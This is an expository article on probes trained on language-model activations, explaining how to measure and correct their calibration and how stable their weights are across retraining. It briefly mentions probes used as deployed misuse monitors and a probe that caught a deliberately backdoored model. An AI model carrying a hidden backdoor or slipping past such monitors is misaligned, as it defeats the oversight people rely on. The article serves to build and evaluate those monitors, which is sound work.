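# Calibration and feature stability of probes trained on neural network activations

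## What a probe is, and the two questions asked of it

A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, without changing the network itself. It is meant to detect some property of what the network is processing, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a request is harmful, or whether the answer the network is about to give will be correct. People use probes to monitor networks and to argue about what networks represent, and accuracy alone is not enough for either use. Monitoring may also require probabilities that match real frequencies (calibration), and a claim about what the network represents requires a probe that comes out much the same when retrained (stability).

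The first studies of this kind date from 2015 and used word embeddings, according to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed in many spots at once. On one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. "Diagnostic classifier" comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. They had trained small recurrent networks on spelled-out arithmetic. To find out which calculating strategy the networks had learned, they trained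 classifiers to predict, word by word, the intermediate results that each candidate strategy would need. They kept the classifiers linear so that these could only pick out information already present, not do the arithmetic themselves. The stability question begins with their suggestion to examine the classifiers' weights as well as their accuracy. Belinkov's review collected the objections made to probing by then, chiefly that a probe's success does not show that the network uses the property.

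By 2026, Google DeepMind had deployed probes that detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. They were informed by the work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) uses probes to estimate whether a language model's forecast of a real event will prove right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a large survey, recommends probes for auditing, triage and, above all, generating hypotheses. It lists evaluating a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use, but it also praises a probe that caught a deliberately backdoored model, because detection doesn't require explaining the mechanism.

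### Activations, layers and a running example

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation, which later layers take as input. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each entry is called a unit, or neuron. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each entry.

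The running example is a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly, before the model starts to answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built one in *No Answer Needed*. They gave the model trivia questions from a public dataset, TriviaQA, and stored the activation at the last token of each question. They labelled the question 1 if the model's answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. To choose a layer, they set aside 10,000 questions and tried every second layer (every fourth in the larger models). Early layers did badly, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the model. On the remaining questions, they trained the probe on four fifths and tested it on the other fifth, in rotation. Collecting the activations took many hours of GPU time, but training the probe took under three minutes on an ordinary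 processor. A probe trained on 2,560 questions did as well as one trained on nearly 50,000.

They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached 0.804 on trivia, 0.732 on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.534 on grade-school maths problems, which is barely above chance. A classifier given only the text of the question did better than the probe on trivia (0.852) and worse on cities (0.663).

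The label here depends on both the question and the model. Other "correctness probes" use a different label. *LUMOS* (2026), for instance, presents each question once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, and the probe is trained to distinguish them. That label describes a finished answer, so there is no reason to expect the two kinds of probe to have the same weights.

### Kinds of probe

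A linear probe computes a score $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$. Types of linear probe differ in how the weight vector $w$ is found.

The simplest probe uses the difference between the class means, $w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ is the average activation of the positive examples and $\mu_-$ is the average activation of the negative ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use this probe to measure how far an activation lies along $w$ from the midpoint between the two averages. They do not convert this distance into a probability.

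Logistic regression does produce a probability, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ squashes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2 ,$$

which is the form in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). The first term rewards high probability on the true labels. The second (an L2 penalty) keeps the weights small, and researchers tune its strength $\alpha$ on held-out data. With an L1 penalty, $\sum_j |w_j|$, in its place, many weights become exactly zero. The outcome is a sparse probe, and the units with non-zero weights make up a short list that somebody may be tempted to call "the correctness neurons".

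Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the class-mean difference and corrects it for how the activations vary within each class. Its weight vector is $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix. The correction can make a large difference, as in a made-up network with two units where true statements average $(1, 0)$ and false ones $(-1, 0)$. An unrelated feature adds the same random amount, with variance 1, to both units, and each unit also has its own noise, with variance 0.1. Both the feature and the noise are normally distributed. The class-mean difference points along the first unit and gives an AUROC of about 0.91. LDA reaches about 0.999 by giving the second unit a large negative weight, because subtracting that unit cancels most of the unrelated feature. The two weight vectors are 42 degrees apart.

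Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a similar picture to argue that logistic regression, which also tilts to cancel such interference, can miss the direction along which the network represents truth, while the class-mean difference finds it. The tilt is still exactly right for classification, so the best probe for prediction and the best probe for locating a property may differ, even on ideal data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) divides linear probes the same way, with logistic regression and LDA in one group and class-mean difference in the other, and finds that its rule for predicting how well a probe carries over to new data holds only for the first group.

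(Support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between the classes, also turn up. They give no probabilities of their own, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had to fit a separate function to supply them.)

All of this assumes one activation per input. A long prompt has thousands, and the sign of a harmful request may sit in any of them. Pooling probes first condense the whole sequence, an $N \times D$ matrix $X$ with one row per token, and then apply a linear readout. Sarfati and colleagues compare three ways to condense it:

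- Mean pooling averages the rows.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, $X^\top \mathrm{softmax}(Xq)$, with a trained vector $q$ that determines which tokens count.
- Covariance pooling computes $\frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$, where $L$ and $R$ are trained projections down to $k$ dimensions. The resulting $k \times k$ table records which patterns of activation rise and fall together over the text.

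The last two probes learn more than a weight vector, which makes their stability harder to assess. In the covariance probe, one can mix the columns of $L$ and undo the mixing in the readout without changing any score. The columns therefore have no individual meaning, and we shouldn't expect refitting to recover the same ones. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, have the same freedom in a model of human preferences built from factored weights, and report only the products that mixing doesn't change.

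Probes with a hidden layer of their own (MLP probes) sometimes recover information that a linear probe misses. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicts success before the answer begins. On one reasoning model, its linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and its MLP probe 0.76. In most of its other comparisons, the extra layer improved the results little.

### The two questions

Suppose the correctness probe is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The probe is calibrated if the model correctly answers about 90% of the questions assigned a probability of 0.9, and likewise for other probabilities.

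AUROC cannot settle this, because it measures discrimination, which depends only on the order of the scores. Halve every probability the probe gives and the AUROC stays where it was, while every 0.9 has become a 0.45. The failure also runs the other way. If the model gets 60% of all questions right, a "probe" that gives 0.6 to each of them is perfectly calibrated and useless for telling them apart. (Expected calibration error is the usual number for the gap between stated and observed.)

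It is easy to mistake evidence that a probe ranks answers well for evidence that its probabilities are accurate. *LUMOS* chooses its layer by AUROC, then averages the probe's probabilities over correct answers and reports the average as a measure of how much knowledge a model has retained. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not validate that average. A stronger penalty $\alpha$ would pull the probabilities towards the middle and could leave the ranking almost intact. The probabilities are also fitted to training data with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, so they reflect a setting in which half of all answers are correct.

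People need calibration when they act on a probe's score, for example to pass a question to a human when the score is below 0.7, or to block a request. Choosing a threshold strictly requires slightly less than full calibration. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds by minimising a weighted count of errors on validation data, so they never have to treat the score as a probability. In one of their set-ups, requests that score between two thresholds also go to a language model, and the probe alone decides the rest. They still need a given score to mean the same thing on next month's traffic as it did on the validation set, which is effectively a calibration question.

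The other question is whether the probe relies on the same directions or units when retrained. This matters to anyone who claims to have found where a network represents correctness, or who plans to edit the network along the probe's weight vector, but someone who only wants predictions can mostly ignore it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained correctness directions on several datasets (trivia, cities, birth years, Olympic medals and arithmetic), and each direction separated right from wrong answers reasonably well on its own dataset. Yet most of the directions from the smaller datasets were close to perpendicular to one another, so they can hardly all be *the* correctness direction. The researchers' interpretation is that some of them capture cues specific to one dataset.

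*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares probes by both direction and prediction. It measures the cosine similarity of two probes' weight vectors, and it tests how well one layer's probe predicts from another layer's activations. The two measures mostly agree in that paper, but they don't have to. Two probes whose weights differ only in directions where the activations barely vary will give nearly identical scores, even if the cosine similarity of their weights is low.

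A probe can pass both tests and still detect something other than what it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) successfully reused harmful-request probes on the successors of four base models. But the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were not. Control tasks, which train a probe on random labels, are one of several checks with a known answer.

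### Three things people call retraining

"We retrained the probe and got the same result" can describe at least three experiments.

**Changing the random seed** changes only the probe's starting weights or the order of its training examples, while the network and the data stay the same. A class-mean difference has no seed. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so if two seeds give different results, at least one run stopped too early. Agreement across seeds is therefore almost no evidence in favor of a linear probe. It is more informative for MLP and attention probes, because different starting weights can lead to different solutions. Kramár and colleagues found enough variation between seeds that they trained many copies and kept the best.

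**A new sample of data.** The network stays the same, but the probe is trained on other questions or on another split of the same ones. The class means and the covariance estimate change, so $w$ changes too. This is the more demanding test for a linear probe, and papers often fail to separate it from the previous one. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) includes a three-seed replication in which one number sets both the data split and the probe's starting weights. The paper discloses this and argues that its decision rule needs the combined variation, which is reasonable, but a reader cannot tell which of the two caused any difference.

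**The network may change.** Someone may fine-tune the language model, release a successor, or retrain it from scratch with a different seed. After such retraining, corresponding neurons may have entirely different roles, as Alain and Bengio noted, so comparing weights unit by unit makes no sense. Fine-tuning can change the network much less. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) refitted a truth probe on 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to play a different persona, and the new probes' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original's. In the running example, the labels change along with the activations, because a changed model gets different questions right.

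With a new network, researchers must also choose whether to reuse the old probe or refit it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports results for both on a reward-trained version of Gemma 9B given a second task. Directions carried over from the first task scored as low as 0.282, below chance, while probes refitted on the second reached 1.000, so the activations still held the information but in different directions. If refitting changes the result, though, the cause may be either the activations or the new probe. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report stability across seeds and data splits, which covers the first two kinds of retraining. On the third, they warn that a probe from one training checkpoint degrades when applied to another.

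## How calibration is measured and corrected

Perfect calibration can be written as one equation, which must hold for every probability $p$:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p .$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probe's probability and $Y$ is the label, 1 or 0. No finite test can check this equation directly. A logistic regression hardly ever gives two questions exactly the same probability, so there is usually only one case at any value of $p$, which is too few to estimate a frequency. Practical measures instead group cases with similar probabilities, compare neighbours or fit a curve, and each of these methods can miss some kinds of error.

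### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups test cases into bins by predicted probability and plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's average probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the probe is calibrated, and those at high probabilities fall below it if the probe is overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a bin of five looks as reliable as a bin of five hundred.

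Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the counts back and reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\bigr| ,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ cases, $\bar p_m$ is their average probability and $\bar y_m$ is the share of positives. Suppose the correctness probe gives only three different probabilities to 1,000 test questions:

| Questions | Stated probability | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of questions |
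|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07, but this is an average over all bins. Someone who acts only on answers scored 0.95 faces a gap of 0.15, which is the example's maximum calibration error (the largest gap in any bin). ECE also ignores the sign of each gap, so an overconfident probe and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

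### The Brier score, slope and intercept, and the Kuiper statistic

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$. When all cases in a group share one probability, as in the table, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\bar p_m - \bar y_m)^2 \;+\; \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m) .$$

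The left-hand sum, 0.0077, is the squared calibration error. The right-hand sum, 0.2168, is the uncertainty that remains within the groups even when the probabilities are right. Together they give a Brier score of 0.2245. The language model answers 66% of these questions correctly, so predicting 0.66 for every question would give a Brier score of $0.66 \times 0.34 = 0.2244$. The probe's overconfidence raises its Brier score by almost exactly as much as its ability to separate easier questions from harder ones lowers it.

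A Brier score reflects calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the task together, so it can't show by itself whether a probe is calibrated. A calibrated probe for an unpredictable outcome can have a worse score than a badly calibrated probe for an easily predicted one.

The calibration slope and intercept describe the shape of the error. They come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the stated probabilities:

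$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat p) = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} + b\right).$$

For a logistic-regression probe, the log-odds are the score $s(h)$. Perfect calibration gives a slope $a$ of 1 and an intercept $b$ of 0. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and in the example it is about 0.43. The intercept, about 0.17, describes the fitted curve at a stated probability of 0.5. No question in the example has that probability, so the intercept does not mean that the probe is too cautious. Because two numbers cannot describe every curve, a miscalibrated probe may still have a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0, for example if it is right at both ends and errs in opposite directions in between.

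The Kuiper statistic adds up the errors in order of probability. With the cases sorted from the lowest $\hat p$ to the highest,

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (y_j - \hat p_j)\,w_j , \qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_{0 \le i,\,k \le n} (C_i - C_k) .$$

The $w_j$ are weights, and the running total $C_k$ starts from zero. The statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest values of $C_k$. With all weights equal to 1, the running total in the example falls to $-0.01$ after the first group, then to $-0.04$ and $-0.07$, so the statistic is about 0.07. This method doesn't require choosing bins, but it does require choosing weights, and errors of opposite sign can cancel if they alternate over short stretches.

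Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used the Kuiper statistic on probes that estimate whether a language model acting as a judge has reached the right verdict. They set $w_j = \hat p_j$ so that errors at high confidence count for more. On one benchmark, with Llama 8B as the judge, they compared the probe with a confidence score based on how often repeated samples agree. The two methods had similar Kuiper statistics (0.072 and 0.077) but very different ECEs (0.119 and 0.193). The weighting or the cancelling of errors could explain why the measures disagree, and the disagreement is a good reason to report more than one.

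### How much error appears by chance

All of these numbers are estimated from samples, and small samples are a particular problem for ECE. Because it averages absolute gaps, random gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling.

Take a perfectly calibrated probe whose probabilities are all close to 0.7, and test it on 300 cases in ten bins of 30. In each bin, the share of positives varies around 0.7 with a standard error of

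$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} \approx 0.084 .$$

The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ times its standard deviation, or about 0.067 per bin. Every bin has the same expected gap and the same weight, so the expected ECE is about 0.07 even though the true calibration error is zero.

That equals the ECE of the overconfident probe in the table. There, however, 1,000 questions in three groups would produce only about 0.017 by chance, so most of the 0.07 is real. An ECE without the number of cases and bins is close to uninterpretable. The chance level grows roughly with $\sqrt{M/n}$: with 3,000 cases in ten bins it falls to about 0.02, and with 300 cases in fifteen bins it rises to about 0.08. (The unweighted Kuiper statistic also has a chance level. For the 300 cases it is about 0.04, the typical range of a random walk with steps of that size.)

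Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the same effect with realistic scores. They fitted a distribution to the confidences of an image classifier and simulated outcomes that matched those confidences perfectly. Then they computed calibration error a million times on samples of 200, using fifteen bins of equal width. Their measure was the root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The results were systematically well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it a problem for developers checking whether recalibrating a probe has worked.

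A common remedy is to subtract the error that chance would produce. For squared gaps, the debiased estimate that Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) analyse in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* is

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\bar p_m - \bar y_m)^2 - \frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{n_m - 1}\right].$$

In the 300-case example, both terms in the brackets average 0.007 and cancel, so the estimate is right on average, though any one sample may give a negative estimate. Kumar and colleagues took the correction from meteorology. They proved that with it, the number of cases needed to estimate the error of a probe with $M$ distinct outputs grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ rather than $M$.

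**Several cases from one question.** The calculation above assumes 300 independent cases. But researchers often sample a language model several times on each question, and its answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. If 300 answers come from 30 questions, with ten answers per question that are always all right or all wrong, each bin effectively holds three cases. The ECE expected by chance for a perfectly calibrated probe then rises to about 0.2.

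Sarfati and colleagues drew ten forecasts per question in some experiments, so they computed their confidence intervals by resampling questions. For each bootstrap sample, they drew questions with replacement and kept all the forecasts for each question together. Resampling individual forecasts would treat ten forecasts for the same question as ten independent results and make the interval too narrow.

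A bootstrap shows how much an ECE varies, but it increases the bias because each resample adds more noise to the noise already in the data. In the 300-case example, where the true ECE is zero, the original sample gives 0.07 and the resampled ECEs would average about 0.09. It is more useful to simulate outcomes from the probe's own probabilities, as Roelofs and colleagues did, to see how large an ECE a perfectly calibrated probe would show on the same number of cases. If there are several answers per question, the simulation also has to reproduce how much the answers to the same question agree.

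### The choice of bins, and doing without them

Sampling noise raises ECE, but binning lowers it because opposite errors within a bin cancel out. Suppose half the questions in a bin have probability 0.62 and the model gets 72% of them right, while the other half have probability 0.68 and it gets 58% right. The bin's average probability and accuracy are both 0.65, so it adds nothing to ECE, although every probability in it is off by 0.10.

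Kumar and colleagues proved that with unlimited data the binned error can never exceed the true error, and that it can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49. In one of their experiments, an image classifier recalibrated on ImageNet had a measured error of about 0.02 with fifteen bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Sampling noise also adds more error as the number of bins grows, so it could explain such an increase, but they report that theirs was statistically significant.

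Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates of calibration error than the usual bins of equal width. The type of bin matters a great deal for probes, because their scores often cluster at one end of the range and leave some equal-width bins nearly empty.

They also proposed a rule of using as many equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods. Ordinary ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error in three cases, and the new rule did so in seven. That estimate came from a curve fitted to data, so the comparison is not quite against the true error.

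Some recent estimators avoid bins altogether. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the cases by probability and multiply each case's error by its neighbour's:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (y_{(i)} - \hat p_{(i)})(y_{(i+1)} - \hat p_{(i+1)}) .$$

If the probe is calibrated, neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If the probe is overconfident in some region, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, so their products tend to be positive. The formula estimates squared calibration error and on average never overstates it, but it assumes that cases are independent. Ten answers to one question have the same or nearly the same probability, so they end up next to each other, and their correlated errors would look like miscalibration.

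The paper also provides a test of whether a probe is perfectly calibrated. One version is valid at any sample size. With 300 cases near 0.7 and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it rejects perfect calibration only when the estimate exceeds about 0.055, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.23. The test is deliberately cautious, but 300 cases are too few to certify a probe.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, instead use the fact that calibration error equals the improvement in score that the best possible recalibration would bring. In the table above, replacing each stated probability with the true share would lower the Brier score from 0.2245 to 0.2168, a difference of 0.0077, which is the squared calibration error found earlier. They fit a recalibration function on part of the data and measure the improvement on the rest, rotating which part is held out. An imperfect function improves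 the score less than the best one would, so on average the estimate is never above the true error. With a different loss function, the same procedure estimates the absolute error that ECE is meant to measure. On partly simulated tasks with a known answer, it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems.

Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem showing that no estimator of calibration error is reliable for every probe. For any estimator and any sample size, there is some distribution of data on which the estimator's average is wrong by a fixed amount (up to 0.125 on the squared scale). In these distributions, the true frequency jumps up and down between almost identical probabilities. There is little reason to expect such jumps from a linear probe, because its probability changes smoothly with the activations. The theorem is therefore a good reason to state the assumptions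 behind an estimate, but not a strong reason to stop measuring calibration.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem in practice. If a grader mislabels 5% of answers at random in both directions, a perfectly calibrated group of predictions at 0.95 will appear only about 90.5% correct, making the probe look overconfident. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) corrects ECE for these errors by estimating how often each source of labels is wrong. The accuracy guarantee for the corrected ECE weakens as the number of bins grows, and any mistake in the estimated error rates carries over into the corrected value.

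### Why calibration is not enough

The constant "probe" that gives 0.66 to every question has a better ECE than the actual probe (zero versus 0.07), although it cannot tell the questions apart. Anyone who picks probes by ECE alone may well end up with one much like the constant probe.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a measure based on decisions. Someone accepts an answer if its probability is above a threshold $u$ and otherwise rejects it. The threshold depends on the costs: if accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best threshold is 0.75. Their measure, EURO (expected utility renormalized by the oracle), compares the value of these decisions with that of perfect ones:

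$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, accepted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}} .$$

At $u = 0.75$, the overconfident probe in the table accepts the 500 answers scored 0.80 or 0.95. Of those, 370 are right, and 210 of the answers it rejects are wrong, which gives a EURO of 0.595. A constant score of 0.66 leads to rejecting every answer and gives 0.607. So at this threshold, using the probe is slightly worse than rejecting everything, even though it ranks the questions usefully. With its probabilities corrected to 0.58, 0.70 and 0.80, the probe would accept only the top 200 answers and reach 0.631. EURO therefore depends on both calibration and discrimination.

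AUC-EURO is the average of EURO over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A perfect estimator scores 1. When half the answers are right, always predicting 0.5 scores 0.75, so the useful part of the scale is narrow and differences of a few hundredths matter.

Subramani and colleagues trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on the activations of six language models, with the model's own confidence as an extra input. On a task where the models had to call software tools, the late-layer version had an AUC-EURO of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a method that only smooths the model's own confidence. But the smoothing method had a lower calibration error, 0.02 compared with 0.07, because it gave nearly every answer a probability close to the base rate. On a summarisation task, the methods performed about the same. The late-layer figure is for the best layer in the last third of each model, so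 it is inflated unless the researchers chose that layer using separate data.

The average over thresholds is also somewhat artificial because it gives equal weight to costs that no single user faces. A developer who knows the costs will learn more from EURO at the relevant threshold.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a probe's output without changing the probe. One runs the fitted probe on new labelled cases, fits a simple function from its scores to the outcomes, and applies that function to all later scores. Probes usually need recalibration. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression without a penalty tends to be overconfident even when its assumptions hold and there are many more cases than weights.

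**Platt scaling**, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines, fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$ in $\hat q = \sigma(a s + b)$ by minimising the same log loss as logistic regression. These are the calibration slope and intercept from above, used here to correct the scores. The slope makes overconfident probabilities less extreme or underconfident ones more extreme, and the intercept shifts them all up or down. As long as $a$ is positive, the scores keep their order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Platt scaling can also convert scores that aren't probabilities, such as the output of a class-mean-difference probe, into probabilities.

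**Temperature scaling** drops the intercept and divides the score by one number, $\hat q = \sigma(s/T)$. A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. No value of $T$ changes a probability of exactly 0.5, so temperature scaling cannot correct a probe whose probabilities are all too high. Guo and colleagues designed it for classifiers with many classes, which all share a single $T$.

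**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, and the data determine where the steps fall. It can therefore correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, including distortions that Platt scaling cannot correct. It may give several different scores the same probability, so the AUROC can change slightly.

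Applied to the 1,000 questions in the example, the three methods give these probabilities:

| Stated probability | Share correct | Temperature ($T \approx 1.9$) | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ECE on the same questions | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |

Isotonic regression reaches exactly zero because it copies the observed shares. It would do so even if the shares were mostly noise, so the bottom row doesn't show how well it would work on new questions. Guo and colleagues often found the reverse order on separate test data. For one image classifier with 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression lowered it only to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, a generalisation of Platt scaling with thousands of parameters, raised ECE to 25.5%.

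Their one explicitly two-class task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, is closer to what a probe does. Calibration error on that task was 6.6% before correction, 1.8% after temperature scaling and 1.7% after isotonic regression. The difference between the two methods is too small to matter. The advantage of temperature scaling on many-class problems is therefore a weak reason to prefer it for a probe, which may well need the intercept that temperature scaling lacks.

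Methods that have more to learn need more data. Kumar and colleagues show that scaling methods with a few parameters need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ cases to reach a calibration error of $\epsilon$, if some function in the family is that good. Histogram binning, which outputs the share of positives in each of $B$ bins, needs on the order of $B/\epsilon^2$ because it estimates each bin's share separately. Estimating one share near 0.7 with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 525 cases, so ten bins take over 5,000. Isotonic regression learns a separate share for each step, so it also needs more data when it has many steps.

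Platt scaling is also noisy. In the example, the slope of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.08 with 1,000 questions and would have one of about 0.24 with 100. Platt scaling is the sensible default for a probe with a few hundred labelled cases, and isotonic regression becomes attractive with several thousand.

Kumar and colleagues object that scaling methods produce a continuous range of probabilities, whose calibration error nobody can fully verify. They instead fit a Platt-type curve, divide its outputs into $B$ bins with equal numbers of cases, and replace each output with the average output in its bin. This takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2 + B$ cases and leaves only $B$ distinct probabilities to check. On an image task with 1,000 recalibration cases and 100 bins per class, the method had 35% less calibration error than histogram binning.

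Recalibration can reduce calibration error without making an estimator less useful. When Subramani and colleagues applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression or a related method to their activation-based estimators, calibration error generally fell and usefulness, measured by AUC-EURO, generally rose, although isotonic regression made one version worse on the tool-calling task. However, recalibration cannot add discrimination. On another language model, applying the same three methods to the model's own confidence cut calibration error from 0.26 to between 0.02 and 0.04 and raised AUC-EURO from 0.51 to about 0.79. The late-layer estimator still had a higher AUC-EURO, at 0.87.

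### Why recalibration needs its own data

With 4,096 activations per question and 2,560 training questions, an unpenalised logistic regression can label every training question correctly, whatever the labels are. Because the probe is always right on those questions, a recalibration function fitted on them would leave its probabilities unchanged or push them even closer to 0 and 1. The slope of 0.43 appears only on questions that weren't used to train the probe. Training on the Brier score, as Radharapu and colleagues do, doesn't avoid this problem, because a probe can overfit that loss too.

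Choosing a layer causes a milder version of the same problem. If a researcher tries sixteen layers and keeps the one that does best on a validation set, its advantage is partly due to chance on those particular questions. Its scores therefore look somewhat more reliable there than they will elsewhere, and the fitted slope comes out too close to 1. Guo and colleagues say that in practice the same set can be used for tuning and recalibration. That is probably harmless when tuning compares a few settings on thousands of cases, but it is riskier for probes, where people often compare dozens of combinations of layer, token position and penalty on a few hundred cases.

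It is safest to use four separate sets of data: one to fit the probe, one to choose the layer and penalty, one to recalibrate, and one to measure the result. If a question has several answers, they should all go in the same set. Kumar and colleagues had 50,000 labelled images for their ImageNet experiment and used 20,000 to recalibrate, 5,000 to place the bins and 25,000 to measure the remaining error. A probe developer with 1,000 labelled questions has too few for this and may have to rotate the questions through these roles, so that each is scored only by a probe and a recalibration function fitted without it. Even then, the correction holds only for cases like those it was fitted on, so if positives become rarer after deployment, the intercept will be wrong.

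## What statistical theory predicts about a probe's confidence

The number of activations a probe reads ($d$) and the number of labelled examples it was trained on ($n$) predict a good deal about its calibration. Statisticians have worked out this relationship in detail for logistic regression. Without a regularization penalty, logistic regression is overconfident, and the overconfidence gets worse with fewer examples per activation. Probes often read thousands of activations but train on only a few thousand examples, so the effect is large for them.

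### More activations than examples

A correctness probe that reads 4,096 activations and learns from 2,000 questions can label every training question correctly. A correct label only requires the question's score to have the right sign, and the probe has enough weights to get every sign right unless some questions' activations are exact linear combinations of others'. Statisticians call such data separable.

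Unpenalised logistic regression has no best solution on separable data. If $w$ puts every training question on the correct side of the decision boundary, doubling $w$ doubles every score and moves every predicted probability closer to the right label, which lowers the loss. Further doubling always lowers it again, so the loss approaches zero without reaching it, and the weights keep growing for as long as training continues.

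Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how they grow under gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After $t$ steps,

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t) .$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight vector that a support vector machine would find, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights therefore converges, while their length grows with the logarithm of training time. Once the logarithm dominates, going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the length. Doubling a score squares the odds, so a stated probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.988 (81 to 1). The stated probability therefore depends partly on training time, even when the data are the same.

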